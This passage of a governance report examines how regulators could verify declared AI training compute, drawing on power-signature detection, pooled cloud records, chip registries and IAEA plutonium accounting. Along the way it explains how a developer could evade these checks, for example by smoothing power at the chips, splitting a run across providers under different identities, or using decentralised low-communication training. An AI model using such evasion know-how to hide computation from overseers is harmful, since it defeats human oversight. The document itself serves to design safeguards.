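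Operators can also reduce the swings without batteries. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes coordinating when jobs start so that their swings partly cancel. This should work best at sites with many training jobs and do little where one run uses most of the power.

Meta's solution is more worrying for the reconciler. Its engineers wrote software that smooths the load at the chips. Ardestani and colleagues report that on a cluster spanning several buildings, it completely removed the pulses due to training and reduced the job's performance by less than 3%. Moving the meter wouldn't help, because the chips' own power use no longer has the rhythm. If that is right, a company could defeat the tracker with a small fraction of the overhead in the simulation, using a tool it had installed to protect the grid.

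The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Meta wanted to reduce the swings to a safe level, and its engineers don't report looking for a faint remaining rhythm with anything like the Viterbi tracker. One of the eight disguises in the simulation also flattened the swings, and the tracker still detected every run. Testing the tracker on a smoothed cluster would show whether the results really conflict, but nobody has done this. A very steady load might also look suspicious at a site that claims to serve customers, because their demand should rise and fall during the day, but this hasn't been tested either.

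### Simulated and real sites

All the detection rates for the building meter come from artificial data. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements of chips and data centres, and say that its output resembles public recordings and matches the experience of data centre engineers. They couldn't check the model more precisely because companies keep site-level measurements private. The inference model has less support. It follows published descriptions of how inference software schedules its work, but Kimpson and colleagues haven't compared it with recordings of any real service.

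A mistake in the inference model would mostly affect false alarms. The researchers set the threshold from simulated inference, so if real inference is more regular than the simulation, honest sites could often exceed it. They recommend setting a new threshold at each site from recordings known to contain no training. The reconciler would need another way to confirm that nobody was training during those recordings, as with the reference recordings for a single chip.

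Real training may also cycle more slowly than the model does. The search range of 0.3–1.7 Hz covers cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but the H100 recordings included swings tens of seconds apart. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6.2 seconds for one training step of Llama 3.1 405B corresponds to 0.16 Hz, also below the range, although shorter pauses within each step might produce a faster rhythm. A 16-second frame can't contain a full cycle of a rhythm that repeats every 20 seconds, but the reconciler could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

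The closest thing to a field test is a recording of about a year from the grid of the electricity company Dominion Energy, described by Cheerla, in which data centre load rose and fell at about 0.40 Hz. Engineers at first mistook the pattern for a stability problem and recognised it as a cycle in the computing work only after long-term analysis. This is good evidence that instruments outside a data centre can detect a rhythm within the search range. But Cheerla doesn't report which jobs the chips were running, so we can't calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from the recording.

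Another oscillation on Dominion's grid, at about 14.7 Hz, came from backup power equipment at a data centre. It was much too fast for the tracker's range, though a meter that samples slowly and has no filter could record it as a slower oscillation. Engineers needed months of grid recordings and confirmation from the site's owner to identify the cause.

Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave as electrical loads and found that most studies of oscillations in their power draw rely on artificial load profiles or on readings from computing equipment. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real multi-chip training with an outside meter but don't yet have the hardware. As of November 2026, no published study had tested a training detector on the measured power of a whole data centre.

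## Training across several providers and in undeclared clusters

The checks described so far apply to a single data centre that the reconciler knows about. A developer could pass all of them and still train a large model by spreading the run over several sites or using a cluster it never declared. Cloud providers could expose many split runs by pooling their records. Finding an undeclared cluster requires tracing the chips, spotting the building or hearing from someone who works there.

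### Splitting a run

Governance researchers use the word "structuring" for dividing a run so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where customers sometimes break up a large payment to stay below the amount a bank has to report.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example had divided its 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run equally among four cloud providers. Each would have billed it for 2.1 million chip-hours, which come to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP even at the H100's peak 16-bit rate. Each provider could correctly conclude from its own records that the job it hosted was below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

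*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes two ways to split a training run across providers. In a sequential split, one provider's chips train the model for a while, then another provider's chips continue from the partly trained weights. In a parallel split, several providers' chips train copies of the model at the same time and regularly exchange updates to keep the copies synchronized. The sequential split is simpler because the training hardly changes.

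Splitting a run across sites also weakens compute accounting. A hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run needs about 7 million H100 chip-hours, which would account for most of the residual at the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example. Spread over eight such sites, it would need about 0.9 million at each, or 0.4% of a site's capacity over 90 days. No method described so far can measure a site's work that precisely, so the reconciler would have to add up the residuals of every site the developer can use.

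### What pooled records could show

Seferis and Fist first argued in 2025 that providers could detect structuring mostly with records they already have, if someone compares them. Their plan assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each one identifies its customers and measures their jobs, and that all of them report large jobs to one another or to a central body. It also assumes that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They count the scheme as a success if it forces a hidden run to take three years or more, because the rest of the field will have advanced by then.

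Each provider first sorts its jobs using three measurements: total computation, computation per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for total computation has to be far below the legal threshold to catch the pieces of a split run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ for a legal threshold of 10²⁶.

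The next step is to examine all of a customer's possible training jobs together. If the jobs ran one after another, their computation is added up. Jobs that ran at the same time count together only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. In the four-provider example, the pooled records would show one customer with four large jobs that together exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors would follow up.

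The customer's identity is the most important link. The procedure works on one customer at a time, so a developer that used a different company name at each provider would look like four unrelated customers. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that customers can fake much of the identity information that providers hold. The jobs might still be connected by their matching start times or by traffic between two providers' servers, but Seferis and Fist don't propose searching for such links between different customers.

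The plan also relies on each provider to classify its jobs correctly, and simple thresholds would flag a lot of inference. A speed limit of about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the peak rate of roughly 1,100 H100s, would make a 10²⁶ FLOP run take at least three years. A company that served a chatbot from 10,000 H100s would far exceed this limit, and its chips' theoretical total would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 117 days. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training and a missed run could be dangerous. Inspectors would still need a good way to tell the chatbot from a training run.

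They also argue that disguising a job can only add activity to it, since the chips still have to do the training. This argument is persuasive for the total computation, but less so for the data exchanged between sites, which better training methods can reduce. The paper doesn't include an experiment, so nobody knows the scheme's detection or false-alarm rates.

### Confidentiality and competition law

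To pool records, providers have to tell someone else what their customers bought. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers, and their scheme doesn't require code or training data. But the size and timing of a developer's jobs are still sensitive, because a rival could use them to guess when a new model is coming. Each customer also needs the same identifier at every provider, or the records won't match, so somebody must keep a list linking identifiers to companies.

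Competition law is another obstacle if providers exchange the records directly. Both EU and US law can restrict competitors from sharing commercially sensitive information, such as how much each customer buys. A public body that collected the reports under a legal duty would probably avoid most of this problem. It could keep the figures to itself and contact a provider only when a customer's combined total was too high.

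Seferis and Fist think the main difficulty is political, since the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest that providers might start sharing voluntarily before such an agreement, but a voluntary exchange would have less legal protection than a government-mandated one.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) agree in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that providers would struggle to detect parallel structuring without sharing information. A provider could monitor how much data a cluster sends and to which addresses, but would see only one end of the exchange. Kryś, Sharma and Egan judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up with the risk.

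### Training with little communication

Parallel structuring used to be impractical because the copies of a model had to exchange updates after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train this way over connections with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

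A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", changes this. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved:

shared update = average over all sites of (weights at the start of the round − weights at the end)

Every site applies the shared update and begins the next round from the same weights. With 500 steps in a round, the sites communicate 500 times less often. They can send even less data by compressing the updates, for instance by sending only the largest changes and holding the rest for later rounds.

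The method makes training less efficient as the number of sites grows. According to Epoch AI, using eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5, so a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run on eight sites would need about 10.5 million chip-hours instead of 7 million. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6, but nobody has tried training across that many.

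In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest training run over the internet by independent participants. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips could join. At least 70 participants did, and an average of 17 contributed in each round. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a conventional data centre. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models trained on different data.

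This run weakens Seferis and Fist's argument about traffic. They expected that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave an exchange large enough to detect, but the experiments available to them used only four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. The Covenant participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146, so they sent over 4,000 times less data than in ordinary training. Each update was about 2 gigabytes, sent roughly every 21 minutes, which is less than many ordinary cloud customers send.

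The participants also exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service, so records of direct traffic between sites would not have linked them. A reconciler would also have to look for customers that use the same storage. The regular timing might help, since the chips trained for 20 minutes and then paused for an average of 70 seconds while the data moved, and those pauses should be visible in a site's power use.

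Google's newer version removes the pauses. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. The sites exchange data in the background while their chips continue training, and no site waits for the others. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

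Google's main purpose was to cope with broken hardware. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a cluster of 2.4 million chips, in which something is nearly always failing. The cluster spent 40% of its time on useful work when it ran as a single unit and 86% when it was divided into 16 independent groups. A developer may therefore split a run for ordinary engineering reasons, so a split run isn't evidence of an attempt to hide it.

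Two other runs in 2026 divided the model itself between participants, so that nobody needed enough memory for a whole copy. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributors trained over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. No participant had the full set of weights, so it is unclear who would have to declare such a run. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion parameters, but its developers stopped training it after two days because they only wanted to show that the system worked.

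| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Location of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 contributors at a time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants on the internet |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 single chips in five data centres |
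| Google's test | 12 billion | Not published | Not published | Four US regions |

(The computation figures come from the formula of six operations per parameter per token.)

Large companies have probably done much bigger runs across several of their own sites. *Multicluster training*, a collection of notes on the practice, records that OpenAI confirmed using multiple clusters to train GPT-4.5, released in 2025, and that Google trained its first Gemini models across multiple sites. Microsoft has a dedicated network between its AI data centres that can carry up to 400 terabits per second. A company with connections that fast hardly needs low-communication methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explores a possible 10-gigawatt run across many sites, because that much power is so hard to find in one place.

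Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community pools its chips with nobody in charge. A distributed run is easier to check against records, since one developer can declare the whole run and list every site. With a decentralised run, there may be no one to question and no obvious way to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues conclude that both kinds make structuring easier, but that computing power will still matter, because the new methods let developers use chips in more places without reducing the number they need.

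Epoch AI reached a similar view in December 2025. The largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. They were growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. Internet runs are much closer to the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so one more year of 20-fold growth would bring an internet run to that threshold.

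### How large a cluster has to be before outsiders notice

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed every existing training threshold using only sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, though this would cost much more than training in one data centre. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, so the costs for the largest runs are very uncertain.

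Outsiders can find big data centres because of the electricity they use, nearly all of which becomes heat that the site must remove. The table uses Epoch AI's earlier figure of about 1,376 watts per H100, which includes power for the rest of the server and the building. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 megawatts with the electricity use of about 80,000 households.

| Cluster | Power | Equivalent in households |
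|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the registration limit in one proposed treaty | 22 kilowatts | 18 |
| 3,250 H100s, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 4.5 megawatts | 3,600 |
| 100,000 H100s, the site in the earlier example | 138 megawatts | 110,000 |

A 138-megawatt site needs a major grid connection and rows of cooling equipment visible from above. Rahman considers it impossible to hide a frontier-scale data centre from satellites and grid monitoring. Sites below the 16-chip limit are too small to find by their heat or electricity use.

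The 4.5-megawatt cluster is harder to judge. Its electricity company would know about the connection, but many factories and ordinary data centres use as much power. A thermal image might show that the building gives off a lot of heat, but not whether the heat comes from AI chips. Either clue could give inspectors a reason to visit but would not be enough to accuse anyone.

Even at large sites, outside evidence gives only a rough count of the chips. Suppose satellite images and the size of the grid connection suggest that a site can use 140 megawatts, give or take 25% (a margin invented for this example). At 1,376 watts per chip, the site could hold 76,000 to 127,000 H100s, and uncertainty about the type of chip would widen that range. If the operator had declared 100,000, there could be another 27,000 undeclared chips, enough for eight 10²⁵ FLOP runs in 90 days. An estimate like this could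 reveal an undeclared site, but it's a poor check on the number of chips at a declared one.

### Tracing chips and people

A chip registry could find clusters of any size, because it doesn't depend on how visible their buildings are. Owners would have to report when they acquired, transferred or scrapped a chip, and investigators could compare those reports with manufacturers' sales. Rahman considers a registry especially useful against distributed training, which needs more chips than training in a single cluster to get the same result.

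The registry would have to be nearly complete, however. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. A registry that covered 99% of this capacity would miss the equivalent of 157,000 H100s, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run over 90 days needs only about 32,500. The registry would have to cover 99.98% to miss fewer than the 3,250 needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP run of the same length. These figures are upper limits on what could be hidden, because the missing chips would probably belong to many owners, most of them careless rather than dishonest.

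Chips could also help confirm their own location. In one proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. Thousands of registered chips failing to reply at once would also be a warning. Another proposal would require chips to renew a licence regularly to keep working. Current chips don't have these features, and most can't get them through an update, so Rahman expects the gap to last as long as today's chips remain useful.

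The proposed treaty in the table above uses only computing speed to decide which clusters must register, but a site's memory limits the size of the model it can train. Rahman recommends also requiring registration for clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, this rule raised the cost of secretly training a 10²⁵ FLOP model by roughly half and required about five times as many sites to reach the same quality. An ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the rule wouldn't affect most small users.

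More sites require more purchases and more staff. At Rahman's price of $25,000 per chip, 3,250 H100s cost about $81 million, excluding servers and buildings, and that spending should appear in company accounts and suppliers' records. Each site also needs workers to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report the operation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar programme for illegal chip exports, and it could serve as a model for a programme covering unauthorised training.

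The table gives Rahman's ratings of the main methods. The ratings are judgements, not test results, and the sizes are rough inferences from the figures above.

| Method | Size of site it could plausibly find | Against non-state groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | 100 megawatts or more, less reliably below that | Not rated | Not rated |
| Grid connections | A few megawatts or more | Not rated | Not rated |
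| Chip registry with location checks | Any size, if the chips are registered | High | Medium |
| Whistleblowers | Any site with staff who know its purpose | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Any size, once somebody suspects it | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | None reliably | Very low | Very low |

Whistleblowers get a low rating against states because a programme in one country can't easily reach or protect people who work for another country's government. A state may also control the electricity company and the records of chip purchases. Inspections could still help, because evidence from one site may lead to others. Rahman suggests visiting all suspected sites at the same time, since newer training methods let a run continue after losing some of its sites.

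## Who could act as reconciler, and what nuclear accounting shows

The closest precedent for making these comparisons is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare countries' declared stocks of uranium and plutonium with their own measurements. In 1969 they first inspected a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The agency asks whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and Baker and colleagues built their framework for AI from those two questions.

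### The material balance

Plutonium moves through a reprocessing plant as liquid and powder, so inspectors have to weigh and sample it. The IAEA divides the plant into areas and draws up a balance for each one between two stocktakings:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include any other increase, and shipments include any other decrease, such as waste or radioactive decay. Suppose an area starts with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 380. The books then show 70 kilograms. If the operator finds only 67 kilograms, then 3 are unaccounted for.

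In a store of intact fuel rods, the missing amount should be zero, and anything else means that somebody has made a mistake or taken something. In a plant full of liquids and powders, it is rarely zero even when everyone is honest, because every measurement has a small error. Inspectors therefore compare the missing amount with the expected measurement error.

They also need to know how large a loss matters. For plutonium, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, which is roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. In compute accounting, the residual corresponds to the missing plutonium, and a forbidden training run corresponds to the 8 kilograms.

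### A bomb's worth inside the error

The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in the balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant. This is a standard deviation, so about a third of balances will be off by more than 1% even when no plutonium has been diverted. Japan's Rokkasho plant has a design capacity of 800 tons of used fuel a year, which would yield up to 8 tons of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Rokkasho drawing proliferation flak* (2005). An error of 1% on 8 tons is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

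Suppose inspectors draw up one balance a year and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They would raise an alarm only if they measured a shortfall of more than about 132 kilograms. If somebody removed 8 kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. It would reach 95% only if they removed about 263 kilograms.

Monthly balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. If the measurement error were still 1%, it would be 6.7 kilograms a month, and a sudden loss of 8 kilograms would set off an alarm about a third of the time. But with twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant where nothing was stolen would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A thief could also take two-thirds of a kilogram a month, which would hardly show in any single balance. The IAEA calls hiding a theft in the measurement error "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted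 for).

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that people always recognised that measurements were too insensitive to detect the loss of a significant quantity at a commercial plant. The IAEA therefore added ways to check that the plant was operating as declared. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems, and inspectors also take random samples and make short-notice visits. At the older Tokai plant, the agency kept one inspector on each of the three daily shifts.

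Seals and cameras give inspectors evidence that nobody has opened a container since its plutonium was last measured, so the old figure still holds. Somebody has to review the pictures, though, and Ehinger and Johnson would have liked fewer cameras. They considered well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003, a Japanese official said that the Tokai plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than the original estimate. The shortfall was enough for about 25 bombs, Dawn reported. By April, the science ministry had explained most of the gap, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

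| Where the plutonium went | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Into highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 |
| Lost through radioactive decay in storage | 29 |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 |
| **Total** | **206** |

The remaining 59 kilograms are more than seven significant quantities, enough plutonium for seven bombs. They are also 0.8% of the plutonium that should have been in the fuel, which is within the 1% error. The ministry blamed a computational error and ruled out theft, and the IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. The balance alone couldn't have justified that confidence, because a diversion of 59 kilograms would also have been within the 1% error.

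Much of the difficulty came from the starting figure. Nobody weighs the plutonium in a used fuel rod, so the figure was estimated by calculating how much the reactor had produced. Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of Tokai's records found errors specific to each type of reactor. Errors like that don't average out over 25 years. Similarly, a developer whose software miscounts operations could build up a large false residual without hiding anything.

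Sorting this out took years, as UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports. Inspectors had worked at Tokai since 1977 but agreed with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste only in 1996. In 1998, they told the Japanese authorities that their results differed from the operator's declarations. The two sides studied the problem while the plant was shut between 1997 and 2000, and the corrected figures came in 2003.

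Another case in the same village ended faster. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) reported that in May 1994 a campaign group called for the shutdown of a fuel plant with 70 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials said the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it.

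### Where the comparison breaks down

In both cases, investigators could look for the plutonium because it still existed. Computation leaves no stock to measure afterwards, so a reconciler who doubts last year's total has only the records made at the time. The finished model may survive, but the developer can move or delete it. Baker and colleagues mention that the IAEA often responds to an unclear result by taking the whole inventory again, which is slow and expensive. A reconciler could recount the chips but not the hours they had run, so a week in which the meter failed would leave a permanent gap in the accounts.

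The comparison with nuclear accounting is more encouraging on size, because a training run can be a larger share of the total. A significant quantity is 0.1% of the plutonium that Rokkasho could separate in a year, while a 10²⁵ FLOP run would use 3.3% of the 90-day capacity of the 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example. If a reconciler could draw up that data centre's balance with an error of 1%, the test described above would catch the run about 95% of the time. With a million chips and the same percentage error, it would catch the run only about 9% of the time.

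But the 1% for nuclear plants comes from operating experience that the IAEA's member states had gathered by the 1970s, and no one has comparable experience with data centres. The errors also may not be random, because a developer can choose how efficiently its chips run and which number format they use. A statistical test that assumes random errors would be too lenient on a developer that introduced errors deliberately.

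Shavit also makes the nuclear comparison because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, just as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, depending on how long they run and how the operator arranges them. But a sample of uranium shows how enriched it is, while a chip that has finished a job carries no trace of what it trained unless it has saved snapshots of the weights, as in Shavit's design.

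Nuclear inspectors also have to deal with trade secrets. Under the IAEA's rules, a country can ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without seeing the process. At Rokkasho, sensitive drawings could stay at the plant under both IAEA and Japanese government seals. Even so, Ehinger and Johnson write that process information remained hard to get because operators often called it proprietary.

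Drawing a box around a group of AI chips would be less useful. As the energy measurements showed, the electricity going in sets only a loose limit on the computation inside. The secrets are also easier to steal, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the product itself. The sealed room in Cankaya's design is meant to prevent such theft.

Totals can be less sensitive than the records behind them. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) publishes how much separated plutonium Japan's reprocessing plants recovered in 2025, how much went into fuel fabrication and how much its reactors used. A government could similarly publish how many chip-hours all its developers together used for training and for inference each year.

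### What carries over from the plants

Ehinger and Johnson say that a nuclear plant operator shouldn't normally see the inspectors' data before making its own declaration, because it could adjust the declaration to match. An AI developer should likewise declare its chip-hours and energy use before it learns what the reconciler's meter recorded.

They also recommend separate instruments for the operator, the government and the IAEA wherever there is room. Sharing instruments had looked cheaper at Rokkasho, but most of the shared systems had little protection against tampering, and adding it later raised the cost significantly. The equivalent mistake at a data centre would be to rely on the operator's power monitoring and try to secure it afterwards.

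How early the IAEA became involved also mattered. It had little or no say in Tokai's design, and the equipment it first tried to fit into the finished plant was unusable or inadequate. An improvement plan that began in 1987 listed 28 needs and lasted about ten years. The agency got involved earlier at Rokkasho but still had surprises. The tank where dissolved fuel was first measured accurately had metal sleeves around its measuring tubes, and air collected under them and distorted the readings. Tests before the plant opened revealed the fault, and the operator had to cut the sleeves away at great cost. Companies are building large data centres now, and leaving space for a reconciler's meters would be much cheaper than finding it later.

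### Four candidates

A reconciler needs to be independent of the developer, have access to records and sites, have the skill to interpret what it finds, and have the power to follow up on unsatisfactory answers. None of the obvious candidates meets all four requirements.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Skill | Power to follow up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Good against companies, poor if the government wants them to win | Good, if the law grants it | Limited at present | Strong |
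| Licensed private auditor | Depends on who pays | Whatever the contract or licence allows | Could hire it | Weak |
| Cloud provider | Poor where it has a stake in the developer | Excellent for its own customers | Strong | Can cut off a customer, but not inspect others |
| International inspectorate | Best between rival states | Depends on a treaty | Would take years to build | Depends on governments |

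These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried any of the four in this role.

A *regulator* is the natural reconciler within one country. It can demand records, impose penalties, and ask for the accounts of every provider a developer used. Its weakness is a shortage of staff, as the small evaluation unit in the EU's AI Office shows. A rival country would also have little reason to believe a regulator that answers to the government under suspicion.

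*Private auditors* have a better record in nuclear accounting than one might expect. West Valley, the plant in New York State that the IAEA inspected in 1969, was a commercial business. Electricity companies sent it their used fuel and usually hired an independent agent to watch the important measurements, and sometimes to have samples analysed separately. Ehinger and Johnson trace the IAEA's own procedures back to these agents. But the agents worked for customers who would lose money if the plant undercounted, and an AI developer that hires its own auditor has no such interest in an accurate count. A licensing body could fix this by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the work.

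*Cloud providers* would make good witnesses, since they hold the invoices, but poor judges, given their ties to the developers they serve.

An *international inspectorate* makes sense if the parties are rival states, but it would be slow to set up. The IAEA began work on Rokkasho in 1987 and was still refining its approach nearly twenty years later, and its project office had five heads between 1991 and 2006. The precedent is also incomplete, because the IAEA's experience of accounting for all of a country's nuclear material comes from places like Japan. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, the agency checks only selected facilities under voluntary agreements, and governments can withdraw material from them, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes.

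The best arrangement is probably to divide the work among several parties, as the IAEA system already does. The plant operator keeps the accounts, a national authority checks them and reports to the agency, and the agency verifies the reports independently. For AI, the provider could supply the records, an auditor could read the meters and repeat samples of the work, and the regulator could step in when the figures disagreed. An international body could later check the regulator's results without building everything from scratch.

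### The promises of 2026

Support for outside scrutiny of AI companies grew considerably in 2026, but mostly for purposes other than checking declared training runs. In September, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to accepting outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI pledged to do the same.

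Neither promise, as reported, includes a count of training computation. An embedded evaluator might still help a reconciler, because someone who works inside the company every day could notice a large undeclared run. But an evaluator who is there to test models may never see a cloud bill, and a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation.

State legislators have also taken up auditing, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. An audit law would help with reconciliation only if it required auditors to test training computation and gave them the invoices and meter readings to do it. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own safety policy could do so thoroughly without learning how many chips were running.

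### From a query to an inspection

Cankaya points out that a mismatch could result from cheating, a flipped bit or a fault in the reconciler's software. The checks won't deter anyone if developers can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if the reconciler treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system before relying on it, to find the common false alarms, and to agree in advance on steps that end in a finding of either error or malice.

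Baker and colleagues suggest a series of such steps, and the 100,000-chip example shows how they might work. The reconciler in that example couldn't account for 10.8 million chip-hours, more than the roughly 7 million that a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs.

The easiest response is to ask the developer. Arms-control treaties have often used a standing commission of experts for this, so that parties can raise questions without making accusations. Suppose the developer answers that 6 million of the hours went into abandoned experiments, and the reconciler confirms this by repeating parts of them. That leaves 4.8 million hours unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden run. The reconciler can then stop investigating, but should carry the remainder into the next period.

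If the answer is unsatisfactory, the reconciler can investigate the same site further by interviewing more staff, attaching more sensors or repeating more of the declared work. Increasing the random checks from the earlier 46 to 70 would raise the chance of finding a 10²⁵ run disguised as inference from 95% to 99%. Further investigation also takes up the developer's time, which gives honest developers a reason to keep good records.

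The next checks are more intrusive. The automated tests could reveal more than a yes-or-no answer, and people could examine the declarations directly. Baker and colleagues would start with the developer's own employees and let the reconciler's staff read the code only if that failed.

The reconciler could also demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation, though the researchers would reserve this for extreme cases. At $2 per chip-hour, a price they use in another calculation, a pause at this site would cost about $4.8 million a day. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a developer can't build up a large violation from small ones that are each too ambiguous to prove.

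A reconciler may have little time to catch a hidden run. The IAEA plans its inspections around how long it would take to turn stolen material into bomb parts, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel. The whole example site could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about three days and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. A reconciler that compares records every 90 days would usually find a hidden run after it had finished, when the developer could already have copied the model. Such a check can deter cheating, but it would rarely stop a run in progress. To do that, the reconciler would need continuous monitoring and the authority to order a pause within days, before it could be sure that anything was wrong.

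A reconciler that investigates slowly also needs access to old data. To protect users' privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might store the data from inference for only a few days if no discrepancy appears. A reconciler that found a mismatch at the end of a quarter would then have no data to re-run. The researchers estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data, so storage isn't the obstacle. As a compromise, the reconciler could pick a small random sample by its hashes while the data still exists, and the operator could keep only that sample until both sides have closed the accounts. If the operator then failed to produce the sample, the agreement could treat that as a violation, whatever the missing data would have shown.
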